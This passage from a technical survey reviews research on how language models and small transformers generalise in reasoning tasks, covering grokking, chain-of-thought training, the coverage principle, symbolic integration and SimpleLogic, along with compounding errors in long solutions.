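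In a larger run, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only. The model then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from nearly zero. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so looking up memorised answers cannot explain the result. The model also did well on every smaller size, so it had learned something that was not tied to eight people. The experiment did not test whether this training would help with larger puzzles, such as those with twelve people.

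Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama-3-8B after training it on answers alone. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal values for 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements about a puzzle, and in the middle layers the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. They tested it on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, which makes near-perfect accuracy easier to reach. The comparison with the base model is more informative, because the same procedure worked much less well there.

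### Grokking

In the Knights and Knaves experiments, models memorised and generalised at the same time. In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a network fits all its training examples within a few hundred steps, but its accuracy on held-out examples stays at chance for tens of thousands of steps before jumping to 100%.

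When Nanda and colleagues took apart such a network in 2023, they found a procedure. The network represented each number as angles on a circle, like positions of a clock hand, and added numbers by combining angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

This works for any pair of numbers on the clock, including pairs missing from the training set. Other researchers have since found that networks can solve the same task with several algorithms.

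A common explanation for the delay is that a circuit that stores the training answers competes with one that computes them. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) traces this explanation to the same 2023 work. Both circuits fit the data, but most of these networks are trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger parameters than computing them all with one rule, so weight decay gradually favours the circuit that computes them.

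Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured when the jump occurs in 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic. The fitted relation is

$$T_{\mathrm{grok}}\propto H^{-0.27}D^{-2.04}\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{grok}}$ is the training time until generalisation, $H$ the width of the network, $D$ the amount of data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the width sped it up by a factor of only 1.2. The formula explains about 73% of the variation, and a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0 separated configurations that grokked from those that did not.

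Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without it. In that model, the starting parameters, the strength of the signal and the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions also matter. *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, from November 2026, proposes that during the delay the network is searching for the right subspace, a small set of directions within a much larger space. The researchers calculated that subspace before training and started networks there, changing nothing else. The median time to generalisation fell from 64,050 steps to 150, and starting closer to the subspace shortened the delay. This is strong evidence for that task because it comes from an intervention, not just from observing training. However, the intervention requires knowing the subspace in advance, which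 nobody does for most tasks.

The main limit of this work for fine-tuning is that it tests generalisation only on held-out pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs. A clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. A network that groks has moved from a lookup to a procedure for this finite set of problems, but it cannot be tested on longer problems because there are none. Dziri and colleagues wanted a stronger form of generalisation from their long training runs on GPT-3, namely success on larger products.

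Language models also go through long pretraining before fine-tuning, unlike the small networks in most grokking experiments. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar delay for grammar during pretraining. The researchers split test items by the model's exposure to related material in its training text, using one group as a stand-in for training data and the other as a stand-in for held-out data. Accuracy rose well earlier on the first group than on the second.

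### Whether a model follows the steps it writes

A model trained on worked solutions could write out a procedure and still get its answer some other way. GPT-3's scratchpads contained restoration errors, where the model reached a correct value from incorrect working, and these suggest that this happens. A more direct test is to train on steps that belong to a different problem. If the model depends on the content of the steps, its answers should get worse.

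In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples, each consisting of a maze, a search record and a correct path. The records came from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each record lists the cells that A* adds or closes, so a program can check a network's record line by line. For a second training set, the team kept the mazes and paths but swapped the search records between mazes.

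Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar swap on synthetic grade-school word problems. The team, which included two of the maze researchers, trained networks with 124 million parameters on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, and a network that always answered zero would get about 15% right.

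The accuracies, in per cent, differ sharply between the two tasks:

| Steps in the training data | Mazes of the trained kind | Cave-like mazes (OOD) | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Word problems, exactly 15 | Word problems, 23 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| From another problem | 83.3 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |

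In the mazes, irrelevant (swapped) records worked slightly better than correct ones and far better than none. The gap between swapped and correct records was larger when the team trained on a different, cave-like kind of maze. Accuracy on fresh mazes of that kind was 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones. None of the swapped-record networks wrote a valid record. One possible explanation is that extra tokens give a network more rounds of computation before it has to answer, whatever the tokens mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related argument that written reasoning carries the state of a computation from one token to the next and need not mean what it appears to mean in English.

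On the word problems, irrelevant steps did not help. Networks trained without steps were more accurate within the training range than those trained on irrelevant steps, and both were close to the always-zero score on longer problems. The 81.7% average in the table is misleading because it comes mostly from short problems that a network can solve without any working. Correct steps did improve accuracy on long problems. It is not clear why the two tasks differ, but a network may be able to find a path directly from the picture of the maze in its input, whereas a calculation with 20 operations needs intermediate values that are not in the question.

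Networks trained on correct steps still sometimes wrote incorrect steps on harder problems. In a smaller maze experiment with 50,000 examples, the networks found a correct path in 67.8% of held-out mazes of familiar difficulty, but in 16.2% of those that needed the longest searches. Among these correct paths, the share with a valid search record fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. On the word problems, 0.5% of correct answers included invalid steps when the problem had 15 operations, compared with 31.6% when it had 23.

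The 31.6% probably overstates how often bad reasoning led to a right answer. In nearly half of those cases, the checker could not parse the text. It also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the right value. Puduppully and colleagues also found that networks could benefit from steps that would never pass the check. When they scrambled roughly the first fifth of the tokens in every training solution, the networks still solved 60.1% of problems with 23 operations.

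Those networks were small and learned a single task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined a pretrained model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on additions of up to six digits. A simple classifier could read the carries from the model's internal values. But when Dalton replaced those values with ones from a problem with the opposite carry, the model produced the expected answer in none of 64 controlled cases. A second, more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Blocking the model's access to a written carry step changed its later predictions more than blocking a random step did. The written carries therefore seem to play some part in the calculation, but the role of the internal ones is still uncertain.

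### Wrong chains of thought in fine-tuning

Several studies have found that training on wrong chains of thought can help, which is surprising if the content of the steps matters. The effect depends largely on how wrong the chains are. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions written by a larger model, sorted by whether the final answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human-written solutions, 38% after model-written solutions with right answers, and 40% after model-written solutions with wrong answers.

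A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. Right answers mattered more on Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to hit a target exactly. Gemma reached 36% with right answers and 16% without. When the team trained Gemma on thoroughly flawed model-written solutions to competition problems, it reached 8%, compared with 17% for human-written solutions and 23% for right-answer ones. They think model-written text works well partly because it resembles what the trained model would write itself. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 20%, which supports this.

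*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.2% on general reasoning benchmarks after training only on mathematics chains with wrong answers, and 51.4% after training only on chains with right answers. Its mathematics scores were nearly the same. This is a cross-domain gain rather than transfer. Much of the reasoning in the "wrong" chains may also have been sound. A language model that labelled the errors put only 222 of 3,660 under logic or calculation and 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System", a name that suggests problems with how the answers were marked.

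In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) controlled the errors more tightly. They inserted mistakes into GSM8K solutions, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step, and in most versions carried the mistake through the rest of the working. As the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%, the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Later reinforcement learning (RL) on the uncorrupted problems reversed the loss, raising accuracy to about 60%.

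Xie and colleagues had seen a milder version of this on Knights and Knaves. GPT-4o-mini still improved when every training solution contained a wrong step, but more slowly, and it ended up less accurate than with clean steps. Shuffling the steps did more harm. These results suggest that fine-tuning can still work when the solutions contain scattered errors, but that consistently bad steps make a model worse. They also suggest that the correctness of the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps.

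### Memorising theorems

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that the problem is what models memorise, rather than memorisation itself. In their view, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on problems and solutions leads a model to memorise which words tend to go with which solution steps.

Models made two recurring errors. The first was applying a theorem without checking its conditions. When asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle with a stated angle, models leaned towards "yes" if the question contained the words "right angle", even when the angle was not 90°. The second was attaching a correct conclusion to the wrong object. For instance, a model may connect "tangent" with a right angle but pick the wrong angle in the figure. Both shortcuts work on many textbook problems but fail after a small change.

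Their method, Theorem-SFT, trains on the rules that the solutions use. Each entry states a theorem's conditions, with counterexamples. It then maps the theorem's general roles, such as "base" and "height", to particular objects and states the conclusion the theorem allows. The team extracted about 6,400 principles from the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 3,800 from a geometry dataset. They also built more than 8,000 chains of two to five theorems in which each conclusion must satisfy the next theorem's conditions.

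On 500 held-out MATH problems, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

Theorem-SFT also raised most scores on other benchmarks, but on LiveBench's mathematics problems the smaller Llama model did better with ordinary SFT, and Mistral did slightly worse with Theorem-SFT than with no fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests concern mathematics.

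The cause of the gains is also unclear. Both methods drew on the same source problems, but the theorem entries spell out conditions and counterexamples that worked solutions usually leave unstated. The entries also differ from the solutions in style. Ordinary SFT seems to have taught the models to write much shorter solutions, and Chandra and colleagues found that just rephrasing human solutions could improve training results. A useful control would be to train on the original solutions, rewritten to be similar to the theorem entries in length and language but without the theorem structure.

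One of the published successes raises doubts about whether the trained model follows the rules it cites. Asked for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, the model wrote 400x instead of 600x when expanding the right-hand side, which led to the cubic x³ − 15x² + 37.67x − 105. It then factorised this as (x − 5)(x² − 10x + 21), which is the factorisation of the correct cubic, x³ − 15x² + 71x − 105, and so got the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. The model may have remembered the roots from pretraining, since MATH is public, or it may have tried likely whole numbers until some fitted. The solution was scored as correct even though the roots did not follow from the working.

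## Coverage: why a million examples can be too few, and why full coverage can still fail

The GPT-3 experiment used a set of 1.8 million problems. A set that size would cover about 2% of the 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and 0.02% of the 8.1 billion products of two five-digit numbers. A model that could only look up stored answers would need a hundred times as many examples for each digit added to both factors.

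A model that multiplied step by step would need far fewer examples, because it could reuse the same one-digit products in every problem. Long multiplication uses only 100 of these, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9. Multiplying all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers takes 7.29 million one-digit multiplications, so each of the 100 comes up about 73,000 times on average.

The number of examples therefore matters less than which partial computations they contain and whether the model can reuse them. Even a very large set of small problems can lack steps that larger problems need. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper can require adding four digits and a carry in one column, but no problem in GPT-3's training set required adding more than three digits and a carry.

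### The coverage principle

Dziri and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 matched stretches of computation from its training data, but they did not work out how far such matching could take a model. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal answer for simple tasks. (A separate paper with the same main title, *The Coverage Principle* (2025), is about how pretraining prepares a model for later training.) Their basic task has two steps:

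$$t=f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3)$$

The training data contain the inputs $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and the output $t$, but not the intermediate value $f_1(x_1,x_2)$. Suppose the task is to add two numbers and multiply by a third, and the training data include (2 + 5) × 3 = 21 and (3 + 4) × 3 = 21. The fragments "2, 5" and "3, 4" give the same result in the same context. If this happens often enough, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. After training on (2 + 5) × 8 = 56, it can answer (3 + 4) × 8 without having learned any arithmetic.

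Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally $k$-equivalent if they share at least $k$ contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them. The $k$-coverage of a dataset is the set of all problems reachable from a training example by one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. According to the coverage principle, if a learner generalises only through such swaps, the training data do not constrain its answers outside the coverage.

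The principle predicts how a network will behave if it only matches patterns. It sets no upper limit on what a network could learn about multiplication, since arithmetic offers other ways to generalise: 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3, and the same operations recur in every column. Chang and colleagues list both as separate mechanisms, and they removed them from their experiments by using random tables for $f_1$ and $f_2$.

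The team trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on tables with 50 possible tokens, showing them 70% of the entries in each table. With 5,000 examples, every new combination of familiar entries was already in the 1-coverage, but a single shared context was rarely enough for the networks to get a combination right. With 10,000 examples, the networks learned well-supported combinations early, while those with few shared contexts lagged even after long training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50. This is weak evidence about networks, because no learner could have worked out the random table entries these problems depended on, which never appeared in training.

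The more useful result concerns how much data a pattern matcher needs. If $n$ is the number of tokens, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner that requires $k$ shared contexts can solve all new combinations of familiar entries, with high probability, once the number of examples $N$ reaches about

$$N\approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 when one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more. In experiments it was 2.26 for the two-step task and 2.58 for a task with three steps, which the proof does not cover. With an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8. The number of possible problems grows eightfold, so the required share of them shrinks, but the required number keeps climbing. At 50 tokens, networks needed about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations.

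Larger networks needed just as much data, with the exponents staying the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the intermediate values reduced the data needed, lowering the three-step exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

One of the tasks stayed hard even when the training data included nearly every possible problem. In this task, $x_2$ affects the output twice, once through $f_1$ and once directly through $f_2$. Two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share $x_2$, so the data provide much less evidence that the intermediate value matters. With 50,000 of about 61,000 combinations in the training set, the networks still did not solve the rest within the usual training time. After 36,000 passes through the data they reached 96% accuracy, but they still represented each intermediate value separately for each $x_2$. Writing out the intermediate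 value improved accuracy but did not fix the problem. Long multiplication has the same structure, since every digit of one factor multiplies every digit of the other, although its regularities may help a network in ways that random tables cannot.

### New sequences of familiar operations

While Chang and colleagues changed the inputs to a fixed set of functions, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, changed the sequence of functions. They trained small transformers to apply two to six named functions to a string of six letters. In one version, each function replaced every letter with another according to a fixed random table. They trained the networks on 80% of the possible sequences and tested them on the other 20%.

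Networks trained only on the final strings got none of the new sequences right, even with just two functions. Their training data included each function in other sequences, and they were 90–100% accurate on new strings for those sequences. Networks trained to write the string after every function got nearly all the new sequences right.

With more varied functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, networks trained on final strings appeared to do much better. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to test sequences that were equivalent to sequences in training. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter and then sorting, so a network can answer the second sequence by treating it as the first. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. The team counted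 two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as little as 1% of inputs, so the 4% figure excludes test sequences with even a slight overlap with training.

The position of each function mattered as well. The team measured how differently the functions were spread across positions in training and testing:

$$D_{\mathrm{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat P_{\mathrm{test}}(T_i)\,\|\,\hat P_{\mathrm{train}}(T_i)\right)$$

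Here $k$ is the number of positions, $T_i$ is the function in position $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If "sort" never came first in training but often does in the test, $D_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is large. Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\mathrm{pos}}$ grew, including for networks that wrote out every step. So training on every function is not enough for these networks. The functions must also appear in training in roughly the same positions as in the test.

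If reuse depends on context, varied examples should help more than additional similar ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found this in image models, whose success on new combinations of concepts depended on the diversity of the data, not just its scale.

If its training data are diverse enough, a network can also generalise to a region they leave out. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from up to 50 examples in the prompt. Each rule corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Once that angle reached about 120°, the networks did equally well on all directions, including those nearly opposite the fixed one. In ten dimensions,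 directions within 120° make up about 94% of all directions, so training left out only about 6%. But some generalisation began at 45°, when training covered less than 1% of directions. These networks also received fresh examples of the rule with every problem, whereas a fine-tuned model has to answer 4837 × 62 without examples.

### Symbolic integration

In some tasks the problem space is so large that no dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of it. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained transformers from scratch to find the integral of a given function, meaning a function whose derivative is the given one. The problems were randomly generated expressions that combined $x$ and small whole numbers using arithmetic and 15 functions such as cosine and logarithm, with up to 15 operators each. By the usual counting method, there are more than 10³³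 expressions of that size, with equal expressions counted separately if they are written differently. The largest training set had 40 million examples.

The networks nevertheless solved 94–98% of new problems from the generator that produced their training data at the first attempt. They could not have stored the answers, but many integrals follow recognisable patterns, which gave them an advantage.

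Lample and Charton generated problems in three ways. The forward method took a random function and asked a computer algebra program to integrate it. The backward method started from a random answer and differentiated it to get the problem, which is always possible and fast. The third method used integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the network's 50 best candidates was correct:

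| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | Integration-by-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The rule was the same throughout, but the problems looked different. Forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their solutions 50, while backward problems averaged 70 and their solutions 21. Lample and Charton concluded that the network trained on backward problems had learned that integration makes expressions shorter. It failed on functions as simple as $x^5\sin x$. Adding the third kind of problem to its training data doubled its accuracy on forward problems, although it still had not trained on any. Only the mixture in the last row of the table includes forward problems, so the 94.3% there is an in-distribution score.

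The forward network solved some problems that the algebra program could not, even though all its training examples came from that program.

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) searched for failures of the network trained on all three kinds of problem, using problems similar to those it could solve. The network correctly integrated $26x^{42}$, but for $88x^{42}$ it gave $8x^{43}$ instead of $(88/43)x^{43}$. With whole-number coefficients from 1 to 100, which the training data covered well, its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of functions of the form $kx^{42}$ and 28.2% of the form $k_1\cos(k_2x)$. It made no mistakes on $k_1\ln(k_2x)$, where the coefficients only need copying into a fixed template. The cosine requires dividing $k_1$ by $k_2$ and cancelling common factors.

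The network also failed on many sums of problems it could solve individually. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a solver that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues added together problems that the network had solved, choosing short ones so that the sums stayed within the training lengths. Its first answer was wrong for 15.0% of sums of two problems, 43.6% of sums of three and 79.2% of sums of four. It failed on 84.9% of sums of two powers of $x$, but unfamiliar numbers may have contributed, because the exponents went up to 1,000 and 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data were between 1 and 100.

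Longer problems from the same generators were harder too. The network's first answer failed on 1.6% of expressions with up to 15 operators, 37.1% of those with 30, and 59.2% of those with 35. Accuracy declined gradually, and the network still solved many problems twice as large as any it had trained on.

A better search through the network's candidates would not have fixed most of these errors. When the first answer to an ordinary forward problem was wrong, the network had given the reference solution a lower probability than its own wrong answer in 91.6% of cases. Welleck and colleagues speculate that the training examples were too thinly spread. Each family of problems, such as $k_1\cos(k_2x)$, gets only a small share of the tens of millions of examples, and many rules other than the true one fit that share. They did not test this explanation by training on denser samples.

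### SimpleLogic

In the integration example, the network may have been too small or the rule too complicated. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) ruled out both explanations with a class of logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts, rules and a query. For example, if the facts are that Alice is kind and tall, and the rules are "if kind and tall, then brave" and "if brave, then happy", then the query "Alice is happy" is true. Proving it takes two steps, so its depth is two. A query that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false. Problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and depths from zero to six. The wording follows a fixed template and the adjectives' meanings don't matter, so the solver needs no outside knowledge.

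Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They first proved that BERT can represent a complete solution, by choosing its parameters by hand. The first layer converts each rule into a list of up to three conditions and a conclusion. Every later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, which means applying all the rules whose conditions are already known to be true. Within a layer, BERT's attention mechanism copies the truth values of known statements to the rules that mention them. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the copied values for the three conditions, the layer gives the conclusion the value

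$$10\left[\max(0,\,a+b+c-2.3)-\max(0,\,a+b+c-2.4)\right]$$

A true condition has a copied value between 0.8 and 1, and a false one has a value between 0 and 0.2. Three true conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, so the expression equals 1. If any condition is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the expression equals 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. A BERT with $n$ layers can handle $n-2$ steps, so the standard 12-layer model can handle ten. The hand-built version solved every problem up to that depth, which proves that a solution exists but doesn't prove that training will find it.

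The team then drew training data in two ways. They did not sample uniformly, because over 99.99% of the problems would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Rule-Priority sampling first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random and then works out the answer. Label-Priority sampling first decides which adjectives are true and then picks rules and facts consistent with them. Both methods can produce every problem in the space. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 examples with each method, 80,000 for every depth, and split them into training, validation and test sets.

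The accuracies, in per cent, at each depth were:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

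At depth six, the Rule-Priority model scored 95.5% on the kind of problem it was trained on but only 57.3% on the other kind, although the wording, the range of sizes and the rules of logic were the same. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. In the second row of the table, though, the model lost little accuracy up to depth three, so it may have learned a method that works for a few steps and relied on something else beyond that.

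Training on both kinds of problem together did not solve this. The model trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth six on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed Label-Priority sampling slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems the same model scored 92.5% at depth two, 65.8% at depth four and 55.2% at depth six.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

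Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable, but it never makes a provable one unprovable. So, other things being equal, a query is more likely to be true when a problem has more rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the query was true in about half the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. Having more facts also makes a query more likely to be true, while having more conditions in each rule makes it less likely, because the rules apply less often.

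These patterns come from logic rather than careless sampling, so any ordinary sampler will produce them, but their strength depends on the sampler. A model that has learned from one dataset how much weight to give a count of 80 rules will therefore misjudge problems from another.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data, in which half the problems were true at each number of rules up to 80. The original model scored 88.3% at depth six on this set and 95.5% on the unbalanced one. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on depth-six Label-Priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The number of rules explained part of the gap, but most of it remained.

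Balancing more features quickly becomes expensive. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature are true, and $p$ is above one half, one has to discard true ones until only as many remain as there are false ones. Keeping the number of problems with that feature constant then requires a starting sample larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For problems with 15 facts, $p$ was 0.908 and the factor was about 5.5. When the team also fixed the average length of the rules, the factor was 20, and when they fixed the number of rules as well, it was 55.6. They argued that nobody could remove all such features at once, because there are too many and some are too complex to identify.

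Other work from the period found similar failures. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested whether models could tell if a set of sentences was consistent, and concluded that the models had overfitted to patterns created by the problem generator's settings. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on SimpleLogic did not improve performance on other logic datasets. Fine-tuning on those datasets did not help with SimpleLogic either, although they cover a wider range of logic.

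### Training on single proof steps

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT with only the final answer to each problem. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, added proofs to the same kind of data and fine-tuned BART, a model of similar size that can write text. One version learned to write the whole proof, ending in "true" or "false", and the other learned to write only the next rule to apply. A conventional program then applied that rule, added the conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the model. If the rule did not apply, the program had the model try again.

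They also repeated the original BERT experiment. Averaged over all depths, the accuracies in per cent were:

| System | Rule-Priority, own test | Rule-Priority to Label-Priority | Label-Priority, own test | Label-Priority to Rule-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answers only | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.6 | 75.0 |
| BART, whole proofs | 84.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
| BART, single steps with a program | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.87 |

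The repeat confirmed the overall failure, but some scores differed. At depth one, BERT trained on Label-Priority problems scored 92.5% on Rule-Priority ones, compared with 66.9% in the original. The new data also help explain why accuracy in the original table rises again at greater depths. About 76% of the depth-six Rule-Priority queries were false, so always answering "false" would have beaten BERT's 69.2%.

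The single-step system was nearly perfect on both sets and on the balanced set. More than 99% of its proofs contained no wrong or missing steps. Its remaining errors included replacing an adjective with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless", probably because of its pretraining.

This result means that the difficulty Zhang and colleagues described applies to training on final answers, not to all learning from examples. The sampled problems contained enough information to learn a correct method, even with the misleading features left in. The number of rules helps predict whether a query is true, but it is almost no help in choosing which rule to apply next.

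Writing out proofs is not enough, though, because the whole-proof model still took shortcuts. When trained on Label-Priority problems, it answered "false" to nearly all deep Rule-Priority queries and recognised only 3% of the true ones at depth six. The system that succeeded used a program to keep track of the proof, as Mohsenvand's system did for multiplication. Similarly, *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) reports that having a transformer choose each integration rule and a symbolic engine apply it made the system more robust than earlier learned approaches.

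Enström and colleagues' comparison also changed several things at once. Dividing the proofs into steps turned 840,000 problems into about 4 million examples, which gave the single-step model more to learn from. The two models' training proofs also came from different algorithms. The whole-proof model was only 84.5% accurate on new Rule-Priority problems, the kind it had trained on, so it may have done poorly elsewhere partly because it had never learned to write these proofs well.

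## Why longer and deeper problems fail

A model may fail on a longer problem even if it has seen every step the problem needs in training. It may make occasional errors, which add up as solutions get longer. It may not have learned a working method, even for the sizes it was trained on. Or its method may depend on something that changes with size, such as a digit's position in the text.

These causes affect test scores differently. If the model makes errors at a steady rate per step, accuracy falls smoothly as problems grow. If it never learned a method, accuracy is low even on problems like those it was trained on. If it learned a method that depends on problem size, accuracy can be nearly perfect up to the largest trained size and drop sharply just beyond it.

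### Slips that add up

Suppose each step of a solution goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other steps, and the answer is right only if all $n$ steps are. The chance of a right answer is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model gets about 90% of 10-step answers right, 37% of 100-step answers and under 1% of 500-step answers. To get 90% of 100-step answers right, it can afford only one slip in about 950 steps.

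Dziri and colleagues proved two propositions of this kind. One covers $n$ separate uses of the same operation whose results the solver then combines. Long multiplication has this form, since it multiplies one factor by each digit of the other and adds up the results. Even if the model combines the results perfectly, its chance of a right answer is below

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n(1-c_n)+c_n$$

where $c_n$ is an upper limit on the chance that wrong results happen to combine into the right answer. In multiplication this is small, because errors rarely cancel.

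The other proposition covers a chain in which each step starts from the result of the one before. Let $s_n$ be the chance that the value after $n$ steps is right, and let $c$ be the highest chance that a step starting from a wrong value lands on the right one. Then

$$s_n\le(1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and as the chain grows, this limit on accuracy approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. If errors occur in 1% of steps and recoveries in 0.01%, long chains come out right about 1% of the time. (As printed, both propositions have the probability of error decreasing with $n$, but the formulas show that it is the probability of a right answer that decreases.)

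The same arithmetic applies to language models and to people working by hand. The error rate is an input to the calculation, which doesn't explain it.

A steady error rate also cannot explain why GPT-3's accuracy collapsed on products of unfamiliar sizes. Multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number takes eight one-digit multiplications, compared with six for three digits by two. If a model got 99% of the smaller products right, it would get nearly 99% of the larger ones right at the same error rate per step. GPT-3's error rate per step must therefore have jumped on the unfamiliar sizes.

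The assumption of independent errors is doubtful too. The errors of Charton and Narayanan's base-11 network depended on how the number ended, which random errors would not. Arbuzov (2025) argues in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors in long outputs matter mainly at a few decision points. If so, accuracy depends on the number of those points, which may grow much more slowly than the text. This is plausible for an essay, where many words could change without harm, but less so for long multiplication, where almost every written digit affects the answer.

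Random slips are also the easiest errors to remove. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews remedies including self-consistency, in which a model solves the same problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. If 37% of attempts are right and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually be the most common. The method does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

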